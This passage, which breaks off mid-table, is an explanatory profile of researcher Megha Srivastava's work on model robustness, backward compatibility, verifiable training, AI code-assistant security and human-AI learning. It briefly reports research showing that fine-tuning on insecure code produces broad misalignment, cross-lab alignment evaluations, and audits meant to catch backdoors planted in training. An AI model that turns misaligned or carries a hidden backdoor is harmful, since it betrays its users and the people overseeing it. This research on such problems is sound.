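# Megha Srivastava: research career at Stanford, Microsoft Research and Anthropic

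## Who is Megha Srivastava, and where has Srivastava studied and worked?

Megha Srivastava is a computer scientist who studies how reliable machine-learning systems are and how people learn and work with them. Srivastava has studied and worked mainly at Stanford University, but also spent a year at Microsoft Research and held a contract role at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In late August 2026, Stanford still listed Srivastava as a PhD student in computer science.

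The early papers, from 2018 to 2020, deal mostly with models that serve some groups worse than others, or that fail when conditions change. During the PhD, Srivastava focused more on people. Srivastava and co-authors have built systems that teach driving and other physical skills, and have tested whether programmers write less secure code when they use an AI code assistant, a tool that uses a language model to write or complete code. Since 2025 Srivastava has also co-written research on AI alignment, including a report from a joint testing exercise by Anthropic and OpenAI.

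Nearly all of this is joint work. Srivastava's list of *Research Papers* had 17 entries in June 2026, and Srivastava is first author or shares equal credit on 14 of them. Computer scientists usually put first the person who did most of the work, so the count is fair evidence that Srivastava played a leading part, though not of who had which idea. One of the other three is a large 2023 study of how people use language models. According to the list, Srivastava led its experimental design and ran two of the tasks, question answering and crossword puzzles. The list doesn't specify what Srivastava contributed to a 2026 paper in *Nature*, where Srivastava is seventh of nine authors.

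### Some basic terms

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It contains adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. During training, a procedure runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps a great many times. A language model is trained on text and learns to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a hospital's own discharge notes.

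Robustness is a model's ability to keep working on people, data or conditions that differ from those it was mostly trained on. For example, an image classifier trained on daylight photographs is not robust if it fails on photographs taken at dusk. Average accuracy is a weak measure of robustness, because a model that does very well for the majority can have a high average even if it does badly for everyone else.

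Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Some scholars use a different standard. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* defines alignment by the broader expectations of society, and includes deciding where to guide AI systems, as well as how, in the problem. Under the first definition, a model that competently helps its user commit fraud is doing what the user intends, even though society forbids it. Researchers look for such problems with alignment evaluations, which test, often in a simulated setting, whether a model tends to act in harmful or unintended ways.

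Srivastava co-authored *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper showing that fine-tuning can damage alignment by accident. Language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also showed harmful behaviour in areas unrelated to coding.

### Stanford, 2014 to 2019

Srivastava's February 2026 CV lists both Stanford degrees in a single entry, running from autumn 2014 to spring 2019: a BS in computer science with honors and distinction and a minor in creative writing, and an MS in computer science with a specialization in artificial intelligence. The bachelor's degree probably came in 2018. Srivastava won the Ben Wegbreit Prize for Stanford's best undergraduate honors thesis in computer science that year. In November 2017, when Srivastava helped teach a class called "Demystifying Hot Topics in Computer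 Science", a short biography on Stanford ESP's *ESP Biography* page for volunteer teachers also described Srivastava as a Stanford senior graduating in 2018.

Srivastava's first research post was as a research assistant in Stanford's Vision and Perception Neuroscience Group, from summer 2016 to spring 2017, with Kalanit Grill-Spector as mentor. The project compared how people and artificial vision models recognize an object after a spatial transformation changes its appearance. Robustness, a recurring theme in Srivastava's later work, similarly concerns what carries over from familiar examples to unfamiliar ones. In spring 2017 Srivastava also studied logic and computability at Oxford through Stanford's overseas programme.

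Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto were Srivastava's master's advisers. Srivastava wrote a paper with them and Hongseok Namkoong on keeping a model fair to minority groups when its developers do not know who belongs to which group. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

Srivastava spent the summer of 2018 at ETH Zürich, the Swiss technical university, working on active learning and adaptive hypothesis testing with Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause as mentors. These methods choose each new question based on the answers so far, which saves effort when each answer takes work to get. In 2019, Srivastava published a paper with the same two mentors on how mathematical definitions of fairness compare with people's own sense of it. That summer, Srivastava was a research intern at Google in Los Angeles,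 working on the robustness of image-understanding models.

That year Srivastava was also a finalist for the American Association for the Advancement of Science's Mass Media Fellowship, which places scientists in newsrooms. This and the creative writing minor are early signs of an interest in writing that reappears in the Anthropic job.

### Microsoft Research, 2019 to 2020

From autumn 2019 to autumn 2020, Srivastava was an AI resident at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, with Besmira Nushi and Eric Horvitz as mentors. According to Srivastava's CV, the project aimed to measure the effects of nondeterminism in the training of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI.

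Nondeterminism means differences between runs of the same training program, caused by random choices or by how hardware orders and rounds arithmetic. A training program typically starts from random numbers and shuffles its examples. Computers also keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

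One such error is harmless, but training involves an enormous number of additions, and graphics processors spread them over thousands of parallel threads. Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh returned to the problem four years later in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They note that two models trained on different types of processor can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions.

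In 2020, Srivastava published a paper with the Microsoft group on backward compatibility, which means that an updated model still gets right what the old version got right. This matters to anyone who maintains a product, because a retrained model may be no worse on average and still fail a customer for whom the old one worked.

### The PhD, from 2020

Stanford admitted Srivastava to its computer science PhD programme in autumn 2020. Srivastava's co-advisers are Dorsa Sadigh and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer and computer-security researcher. According to Stanford's page for Sadigh's lab, the group works on algorithms that let AI agents and autonomous systems interact safely and reliably with others, including people. This unusual pairing of advisers accounts for the range of Srivastava's publications, which cover both driving lessons and checking a graphics processor's arithmetic.

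Liang was Srivastava's adviser for the master's degree, not the doctorate. The two went on publishing together, with a 2021 paper on controlling robots with language, which Sadigh also co-wrote, and the 2023 study of people using language models.

Srivastava's stated interests have shifted somewhat over the doctorate. A first-year speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, focused on reliability, security and safety in human-AI systems. By February 2026 the CV listed AI and education first, followed by human-AI interaction and then machine-learning safety and security. Srivastava still works on security, including on *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), for which all four authors, Srivastava among them, claim equal credit. *Hawkeye* reproduces on an ordinary processor, to the last digit, the matrix multiplications that a graphics processor performed for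 a machine-learning model, so that an outsider can audit the work.

From autumn 2023 to winter 2024, Srivastava was a visiting student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, hosted by Jacob Andreas. Two papers with Andreas came out in final form only in 2026. Such delays are common and make publication dates a poor guide to who worked with whom and when, so the table groups the main co-authors by the post or adviser that connects them with Srivastava.

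| Period and setting | Main co-authors | Subject of the joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, BS and MS, 2014–2019 | Kalanit Grill-Spector; Tatsunori Hashimoto, Percy Liang, Hongseok Namkoong | Object recognition; fairness and robustness |
| ETH Zürich, summer 2018 | Hoda Heidari, Andreas Krause | People's views of fairness |
| Microsoft Research, 2019–2020 | Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar, Shital Shah, Eric Horvitz | Backward compatibility |
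| PhD with Sadigh, from 2020 | Siddharth Karamcheti, Erdem Bıyık, Suvir Mirchandani, Yuchen Cui, Noah Goodman | Robot control; teaching physical skills |
| PhD with Boneh, from 2020 | Neil Perry, Deepak Kumar, Simran Arora, Erez Badash, Ilan Komargodski | AI code assistants; verification of training |
| MIT visit, 2023–2024 | Jacob Andreas, Cédric Colas, Alexis Ross, Jeremiah Blanchard | Language in AI learning; how students program |
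| Driving studies with Toyota Research Institute, published 2025–2026 | Deepak Gopinath, Guy Rosman, Emily Sumner, Andrew Silva | AI assistance for student drivers |
| Alignment research, published 2025–2026 | Sam Bowman and others for Anthropic; Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others | Alignment evaluation; fine-tuning and misalignment |

Two fellowships have paid for much of Srivastava's doctorate. The US National Science Foundation awarded Srivastava a Graduate Research Fellowship in 2018, before the PhD began, and the CV lists it as running until 2023. An IBM PhD Fellowship followed for 2023–2024. According to AI-ALOE's *Grace Guo receives distinguished 2023 IBM PhD Fellowship Award* (2024), the 2023 award went to ten people, out of hundreds of applicants from 59 universities in 14 countries.

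In 2023, the University of Maryland named Srivastava a Rising Star in Machine Learning, and Srivastava was also a Women in National Security Scholar, with a project on AI literacy at Stanford's Gordian Knot Center. In 2025, Srivastava was selected for the Pioneers programme of the main conference on human-robot interaction. Srivastava has also been a course assistant for Stanford's introductory courses in artificial intelligence (2018) and cryptography (2025), has edited the Stanford AI Lab's blog since 2020, and has mentored undergraduate and master's students in research. One of them, Reihaneh Iranmanesh of Amherst College, shares first authorship with Srivastava on a 2025 paper on driving.

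### Anthropic, and the position in 2026

In the February 2026 CV, Srivastava lists a current role at Anthropic in San Francisco as "Member of Technical Staff (Contractor)". AI companies use "member of technical staff" for many kinds of engineers and researchers, but Srivastava describes the work more specifically under the title: "Support research projects and writing." Srivastava has also called the job "AI Science Writer".

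The CV doesn't give a start date or team for the role. Srivastava had probably started by the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment evaluations on each other's models, because Srivastava is second of eight authors on Anthropic's half of the results. OpenAI (2025) published its half on August 27. Anthropic's *Alignment* team does this kind of testing, and its page describes checking that models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances. However, co-authoring one report is not enough to show that Srivastava is on that team.

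Srivastava's academic papers have stayed separate from the contract. The January 2026 *Nature* paper lists Stanford among its authors' institutions, but not Anthropic. In May 2026, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Proximal State Nudging* a way for driving assistance to help people without eroding their skill. Srivastava is the first author, with Stanford as the only affiliation, and the co-authors come from Stanford, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Toyota Research Institute.

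In late 2025, Srivastava was starting to think about "whether or not I would enjoy staying in academia". The remark comes from *Notes from an AI-Led Research Project on Pharmacovigilance* (Srivastava, 2025), an essay on letting Claude lead a small study of drug side effects.

Srivastava was still working on the doctorate in the summer of 2026. In June, Stanford University's profile of Sadigh listed Srivastava among the students whose dissertations Sadigh co-advises. In early August, the lab's page listed Srivastava as a current PhD student. The page was not simply out of date, because its alumni section already included three people who had finished in 2026, along with their next employers. Stanford's student profile of Srivastava, from August 25, is the latest of these records. No public notice of a completed PhD or a new post had appeared by early December 2026, and nothing after February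 confirms that the Anthropic contract is still running.

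## What did Srivastava's research show about making models reliable?

Srivastava's papers on reliability cover who is affected by a model's errors, whether an update breaks something that used to work, and whether an outsider can check how a company trained the model. Developers often judge a model by its average accuracy on a test set, which doesn't measure any of these.

### High error for a minority

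Suppose 90% of a speech recognizer's users have a common accent, and its error rate for them is 5%. For the other 10%, the error rate is 40%. The average is only 8.5%. Lowering the majority's error rate by one point reduces the average as much as lowering the minority's by nine points, so training that minimizes average error tends to favour the majority.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this gap representation disparity. They show that it can grow. People who get bad results are more likely to leave, and a company that retrains on its users' data then has fewer examples from the minority. The next model serves that group even worse. The paper describes the number of users in group *k* with this equation:

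$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users in round *t*, $R_k$ is the group's average loss (a numerical measure of error), $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay when the loss is at that level, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. Groups that start out equal can become unequal, because a small chance difference in one round affects the next model. In a simulation with two equal groups, ordinary training worked well for both at first, but on most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

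An obvious remedy is to measure each group's error and train for the worst-off group. However, many services don't know their users' accent, race or first language. Distributionally robust optimization doesn't need those labels. It minimizes the highest average loss that could result from reweighting the data within a set limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in B(P,r)} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

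The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $Z$ for one example, and $\ell(\theta; Z)$ for the model's loss on that example. $P$ is the distribution the data came from, and $Q$ is a reweighted version of it. $B(P,r)$ contains every $Q$ within distance $r$ of $P$, measured by chi-squared divergence. $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average under $Q$, and "sup" means the highest such average.

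The developer guesses the smallest group's share of users, $\alpha_{\min}$, and sets $r = (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$. For a share of 20%, $r$ is 16. The set $B(P,r)$ then includes each group's own data distribution, provided the group is at least that large. The worst-case loss over the set is therefore an upper limit on the average loss of every such group, and reducing it lowers that limit.

In practice, this takes only a small change to ordinary training. The developer sets a cutoff $\eta$. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes the square of its loss minus $\eta$. With a cutoff of 1, losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 contribute 0, 0.25 and 4, so training concentrates on the examples the model handles worst.

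The team tested the method on autocomplete for tweets. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, with varying proportions of African-American English and Standard-American English. Crowdworkers then retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the system's help, rated their satisfaction out of 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The team collected 1,000 sets of answers and used them to simulate repeated retraining. For African-American English, median satisfaction was 3.7 with ordinary training and 4.0 with the robust method, and retention rose from 70% to 85%. Scores for Standard-American English fell slightly. This evidence is indirect, because the team simulated users leaving, and the workers copied tweets in an assigned dialect that may not have been their own.

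The worst-case reweighting also may not match any real group. It can collect the hardest examples from all groups, which makes the ceiling too high to be of much use. Mislabelled or malicious data also have high loss, so training gives them extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from those known to suffer discrimination. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) addresses the same problem of missing demographic labels, but trains a second model to learn which examples should count for more.

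Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, use human common sense to make the worst case more realistic. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that fails elsewhere. For example, obesity generally predicts heart disease, but a model that relies on it may do badly among smokers, who are often thinner and at higher risk. The team showed crowdworkers training examples with the correct answers and asked what else might explain them. Robust training then guarded against changes in how common those explanations and the measured features are, rather than against every possible reweighting of the data. In one test, only some of the training images of digits were upside down, but all of the test images were. Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the workers' explanations, and 52% when training used the true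 rotations. Shuffling the explanations among the images lowered accuracy to 42%, so their content mattered. The gain was smaller on New York police stops, where the model learned mostly from Manhattan and had to predict which stops in Brooklyn led to an arrest. Accuracy there rose from 60.5% to 62%. Annotation is also expensive. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, avoid that cost by detecting suspect attributes automatically, and their method outperforms earlier ones on five real-world datasets.

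Both of these methods treat unfairness as a matter of who gets the errors, but most people in the ETH Zürich study seemed to judge it differently. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed participants two hypothetical algorithms' predictions for the same ten people, along with the true outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Srivastava worked on the study's adaptive questioning, called active learning, which cut the number of comparisons needed to tell which of four definitions of fairness a person's choices fitted from at least 600 to about 20. The choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the skin cancer scenario fitted demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group, whether or not they are correct. The team had expected people to want equal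 error rates in the crime predictions and equal accuracy in the cancer predictions. Each scenario had 100 participants, who were younger and more liberal than the US public and had no personal stake in the outcome. The cancer result may also depend on the presentation, because only 9 of 20 people matched demographic parity in a smaller trial that displayed the figures for each definition, compared with 17 of 20 for crime. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) makes the more basic objection that surveys of this kind assume people are good judges of what is fair.

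### Updates that break what used to work

To measure backward compatibility, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, use a compatibility score from earlier research on human-AI teams:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

Suppose the old model gets 90 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 93. If the new model fails 5 of the 90 that the old one got right, compatibility is 85/90, or 94.4%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would see a gain of three points and miss the five new failures.

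When a new model is very accurate, this score can be high even if nearly all of its remaining errors are new. The team therefore added a second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made. In the example, the new model makes 7 errors and 2 of them are old, so the second score is 28.6%. The second score is useful when other software, or a person, can already catch the old errors.

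The experiments simulated a common kind of update, in which a company adds a larger, messier dataset to a small, clean one. In one test, the team swapped some labels between similar classes, such as cars and trucks. When 30% of those labels could be swapped, the new model was more accurate overall and on both affected classes, but its compatibility fell slightly and a clearly larger share of its errors were new.

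Checking accuracy class by class doesn't always reveal the damage. When the team flipped labels on comedy reviews in a set of film reviews, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews over a range of noise levels but fell for comedies. Accuracy checks would have revealed the drop only if a developer had thought to test comedies separately. With compatibility, the developer doesn't have to guess which group to test, because the measure counts every case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The developer can then look at what those cases have in common.

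The clearest example is a program that reads printed characters. The team retrained it on five times as much data, with 25% label noise between look-alikes such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77% and compatibility was 89%, but accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89% to 10%. A fraud filter that searches receipts for fake names such as "G00gle" needs to read these look-alikes correctly. The team estimated that the chance of misreading another fake name, "Nlke", rose from 55% to 86.4%, assuming that a single misread character is enough to defeat the filter.

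An update with a low compatibility score may still be worth adopting, because the cases it newly gets wrong may be rare in real use, or a large gain in accuracy may outweigh them. The scores also depend on how well the test set represents real use, and the noise in these experiments was artificial. The team tried an existing remedy, an extra training penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. It improved both accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on the mislabelled classes stayed below the level reached with clean labels.

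Retraining a model can reduce compatibility even without new data. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random starting numbers and the order of the examples. The models averaged 70.5% accuracy, but compatibility between the two in a pair averaged 94.5%, meaning that the second model got about one in 18 of the first model's correct cases wrong. Reusing the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, removes this kind of randomness, but differences between computer chips are harder to remove.

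### Checking how a company trained a model

Srivastava studied nondeterminism as a resident at Microsoft and returned to it at Stanford as a security problem. Clients who can't afford to train a large model may pay a company to do it. That company could stop early to save money, add misleading data, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes how a third party could detect this. The approach is "optimistic" because nobody repeats the training unless the client suspects a problem.

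The auditor receives the data, settings and random seed, and repeats the training run. At regular checkpoints, the trainer and the auditor each compute a hash of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights do. Each party combines its hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. If the two final hashes match, so do the runs. If not, the parties follow the differing branch back down the tree to the first checkpoint in dispute, which takes ten steps for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then needs to rerun only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to see who is at fault.

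The audit fails if two honest runs produce different weights, which usually happens when they use different types of graphics processor (GPU). GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides up the arithmetic differently on each. They also differ in memory speed, which affects the order in which operations finish. Each change of order can alter the rounding, and the differences build up over a long run. Standard software settings can make a run repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types.

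Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round after each layer of the network. This removes most of the differences between their results, because the differences start in the last few digits. Differences can remain when a value falls close to a rounding boundary. For example, if both round to whole numbers, a trainer that gets 2.5001 rounds to 3 while an auditor that gets 2.4999 rounds to 2, and the runs diverge from then on. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log, in this case rounding up to 3.

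If the auditor copied every rounding decision, it would create new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 2.9999 and the auditor gets 3.0001. The trainer rounds up to 3, but an auditor who also rounded up would get 4. The trainer therefore records a direction only when a value is further than a threshold from its rounded result, and otherwise writes "ignore". This works only if the two GPUs' results always differ by less than twice the threshold. The team chose thresholds by measuring how much real GPUs differ on each kind of operation.

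The method gave identical weights across three types of NVIDIA GPU. The team tested it by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The costs for a single training step were:

| Cost per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
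| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed rounding log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections the auditor made | about 25 | about 21 |

Storage is the main drawback. At 96 MB per step, the log for 100,000 steps would take up 9.6 terabytes. Almost all of it is unnecessary, since the auditor used only about 25 of about 456 million entries per step for ResNet-50, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones will matter. The alternatives need more storage or time. An earlier scheme that saves the model's weights would need 2.78 GB per step for GPT-2, about 140 times as much as this method. Cryptographic proofs don't require a trusted auditor, but one such system took 22 minutes for a single step on a small image model, where this method took 6 seconds.

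The scheme depends on at least one honest auditor, and the trainer must be willing to share the model with that auditor. A dishonest trainer could also choose its roundings to favour one possible model over another. It seems to have little room to do this, because every possible model must still come from the agreed data and settings. In the team's tests, changing the GPU altered the weights less than a hundredth as much as changing the order of the data. The paper leaves a full analysis of such manipulation to future work, along with training spread over many machines.

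*Hawkeye*, which replays a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, doesn't need the log. Badash and colleagues first had to work out how NVIDIA's chips add numbers. To find the order of addition, they mixed tiny numbers with large ones that cancel each other out. Rounding erases the tiny numbers that the chip adds in the same batch as the large ones, but the others remain in the sum. These tests showed that chips of the Ampere generation add sixteen products in two batches of eight, and the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once.

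With this approach, the trainer can run its usual code at full speed and store no rounding log. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the trainer used. The software matched the chips exactly on all 100,000 random small-matrix multiplications in the test. However, the auditor has to do extra computation, which is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, and training a large model involves a huge number of multiplications. The team has not yet used *Hawkeye* to replay a whole model. It covers only NVIDIA chips, and some common operations, such as attention in language models, need more work.

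Other groups avoid the differences from the start. *Verde* (2025) gives the same job to several trainers, makes their results identical with a software library called RepOps, and needs at least one trainer to be honest. *EigenAI* (2026) checks a model's answers rather than its training, and requires everyone in a deployment to use the same GPU architecture.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, have gone furthest with whole training runs. Their company, Gensyn, used RepOps to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on a cluster of machines. Anyone can replay a single step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same result, even on a different make of chip. This deals with the distributed training that the 2024 paper left open. Replaying the whole run that way isn't feasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. RepOps gets its exact match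 by fixing the order of addition on every chip, which slows training, and a developer has to build the run on it from the start. *Hawkeye*, by contrast, is meant to work with the code that trainers already use.

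## What did Srivastava find about people who write code, learn or do research with AI?

People can get bad results from a reliable model if they trust it too much or use it carelessly. Several of Srivastava's papers therefore measure what people achieve with an AI system, not just how the system performs alone. How well people thought the AI had helped them often didn't match their results.

### Code security with an AI assistant

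In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on programmers. Perry and Srivastava share first authorship, and Boneh is a co-author. The team recruited 54 people, most of them students, and analysed the work of 47, excluding those who quit or failed a simple programming question. The team randomly assigned 33 of the 47 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

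Participants had up to two hours for six short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. The team later dropped one task, which asked for code to display a user's text in a browser, because its wording was too vague. The table shows the share of each group whose answer was fully secure. The last column lists the differences the paper reports as statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

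| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Significant difference reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | More insecure answers with the assistant (p = 0.017) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | Fewer secure answers (p = 0.039) |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | More errors with links to other folders (p = 0.019) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | More answers open to SQL injection (p = 0.041) |
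| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | More integer overflows |

The assistant often produced code that worked but missed a security requirement. For the file task, its code tended to check only that a path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../private" passes that check, but ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads outside "/safedir". For the database task, its code often pasted the user's input straight into a command. Someone could then enter a "name" that contains a command, which the database would run. This attack is called SQL injection, and the standard defence is to send the command and the data separately.

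The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the abstract's "significantly less secure code" suggests. When the team pooled the five tasks and controlled for programming experience, student status and security classes, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. When they ran the same analysis on each task separately, no effect of the assistant remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

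The SQL injection result is also doubtful. The paper's text gives the share of vulnerable answers in the group without an assistant as 7%, but its table implies 21%, the only figure that makes that group's answers add up to 100%. A standard test comparing 36% with an assistant to 21% without one gives a p-value of about 0.3, which is no evidence of a difference.

On every task, participants with the assistant were also more confident, on average, that their answers were secure than participants without it. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, average agreement with "I think I solved this task securely" was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. On the file task, participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers did, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5.

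Participants who described the task precisely, wrote the first line of the function themselves, or asked for small helper functions tended to write more secure code. Those who used the assistant's last answer as their next prompt often accepted the result, but it was less often secure. Participants had significantly edited the assistant's output in 87% of the secure answers.

The assistant also had a temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's outputs are. On the encryption task, 20% of participants who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. Because participants chose their own settings, this doesn't show that a higher temperature makes code safer. Those who changed the setting may have been more careful programmers.

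### Later evidence on AI-assisted code

Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, the group without an assistant had only 14 people, and Codex is long out of date. Earlier evidence was also inconclusive. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C. Students with an AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect on their C task.

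Jost and colleagues ran a larger trial with 159 developers, most of them freelancers, comparing the free and paid versions of Google's Gemini with no AI. Each developer built a small web application with user accounts. The team scored the working applications from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five common weaknesses avoided. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction from the 2023 result.

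The benefit of Gemini seemed to depend on the type of security weakness. Of the applications written without AI, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those written with free Gemini and 20% of those written with paid Gemini. But at least 93% of the applications in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site sends requests in a logged-in user's name. More experienced programmers wrote safer code, and Gemini did not make up for a lack of experience.

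*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. On the harder task, which involved getting permission to read a Gmail inbox, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91%. It had no significant effect on security, and no solution was fully secure with or without it.

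The developers knew that the team would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. In 88 self-assessments, they acknowledged an insecure solution 11 times. Overconfidence was common in both groups, and Copilot had no significant effect on it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggests that developers who use AI have shifted to thinking about security mainly when they review code rather than while they write it.

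Asking Copilot to review code fixes some security flaws but not others. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the cases where the program didn't check that it had reached the right server. It neither fixed nor mentioned several flaws in the Gmail login.

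Part of the 2023 finding still holds. People who write code with an AI assistant often leave security flaws in it and think it is safer than it is. The claim that they do worse than people without AI has less support, because neither of the 2026 trials found this. Both trials used short tasks and models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about the AI agents that write and run whole programs in late 2026.

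### When people misjudge how much AI helps

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues measured how well people did when they used a language model, whereas most tests score a model's answers to fixed prompts. They called their method HALIE. They collected 1,015 sessions with four models on five tasks, from casual conversation to writing metaphors.

In the question-answering task, 342 crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions, half of them with a model's help. People who used TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, got 69% right with its help, while users of the other three models got 48% to 54%. A model's score on its own didn't always predict how much it helped people. TextBabbage, a smaller model, was the least accurate on nutrition questions when it answered alone, but people who used it tied for the best results.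 Such reversals were in the minority.

Srivastava was the only author of the crossword section. In the experiment, 350 people each worked on one of five puzzles for about half an hour while chatting with a model. Participants rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one. On another, they did worse than users of lower-rated models. The team attributes this to fluent, confident mistakes that sound helpful. One player, for example, read in a TextBabbage response that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. The experiment compared models only with each other, so it can't show whether people would have done better without AI.

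People also adapted to the model they were using. They asked fewer full questions over time, and some users of the less polished models learned to type the start of a sentence for the model to finish. In a 2023 follow-up for CRFM, Stanford's research center on large AI models, Srivastava and John Thickstun noted that the data came from spring 2022 and that the models were already outdated. The two researchers could still reproduce several of the wrong answers with ChatGPT and Llama 2, but those checks don't show whether people misjudge current models in the same way.

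### Teaching people a skill

An assistant can improve someone's performance without teaching them anything. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, tried to avoid this in a car-racing simulator. Their system, Z-COACH, shares control of the car with the student:

$$\text{action} = \alpha \times \text{agent's action} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{student's action}$$

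With $\alpha$ at 0.8, if the agent would turn the wheel 20 degrees and the student turns it 10, the car gets 18. Students first drive with this help and without it. The system then scores each skill *z*, such as steering or braking, by how much the help improved their driving:

$$\text{zpd}(z) = \sum_i p_{z,i}\,\big(\text{score with help}_i - \text{score alone}_i\big)$$

Here *i* is a section of the track, and $p_{z,i}$ is how likely that section is to involve the skill. The name comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The system gives the student full command of whichever control scores highest (steering, throttle or brake), and the agent keeps most of the command over the other two. For example, a student who needs to practise steering does all the steering while the agent mostly manages the speed.

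The study had 50 participants, none of whom had driven on a race track. The team used the first 20 to compare strong and weak help as ways of finding the right skill. With strong help, the system's choice matched a professional racing coach's more than 90% of the time. The team then randomly assigned the other 30 to five minutes of either coaching or practice alone. Everyone drove unassisted before and after.

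| Average change after five minutes | Practice alone | Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 11 seconds faster | 29 seconds faster |
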